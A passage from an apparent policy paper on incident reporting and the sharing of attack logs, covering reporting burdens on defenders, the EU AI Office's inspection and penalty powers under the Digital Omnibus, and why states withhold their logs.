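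Reporting also takes time that defenders could spend responding to the attack. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) lists reporting requirements as a constraint on defenders, along with each group's fragmented view of an attack. A short alert during the incident, with a full report afterwards, would take less time away from the response.

The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers that such a system would need. The office can require operators under its authority to give it access to their AI systems, order them to preserve data and carry out inspections. It can also impose daily penalties on them of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. These powers are for enforcing the AI Act, so they would not by themselves create a general exchange of attack records.

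States are the least likely to share their logs. Some of the operating rules for the White House programme are in a classified annex, and a government that hides its attacks will not send the victim its logs. Allies can still share what they learn from being attacked, and Baldoni proposes that the United States and Europe agree on compatible procedures for containing attacks and sharing information. In a conflict between hostile states, each side will probably have to rely on its own records and whatever it can capture or infer from the other.
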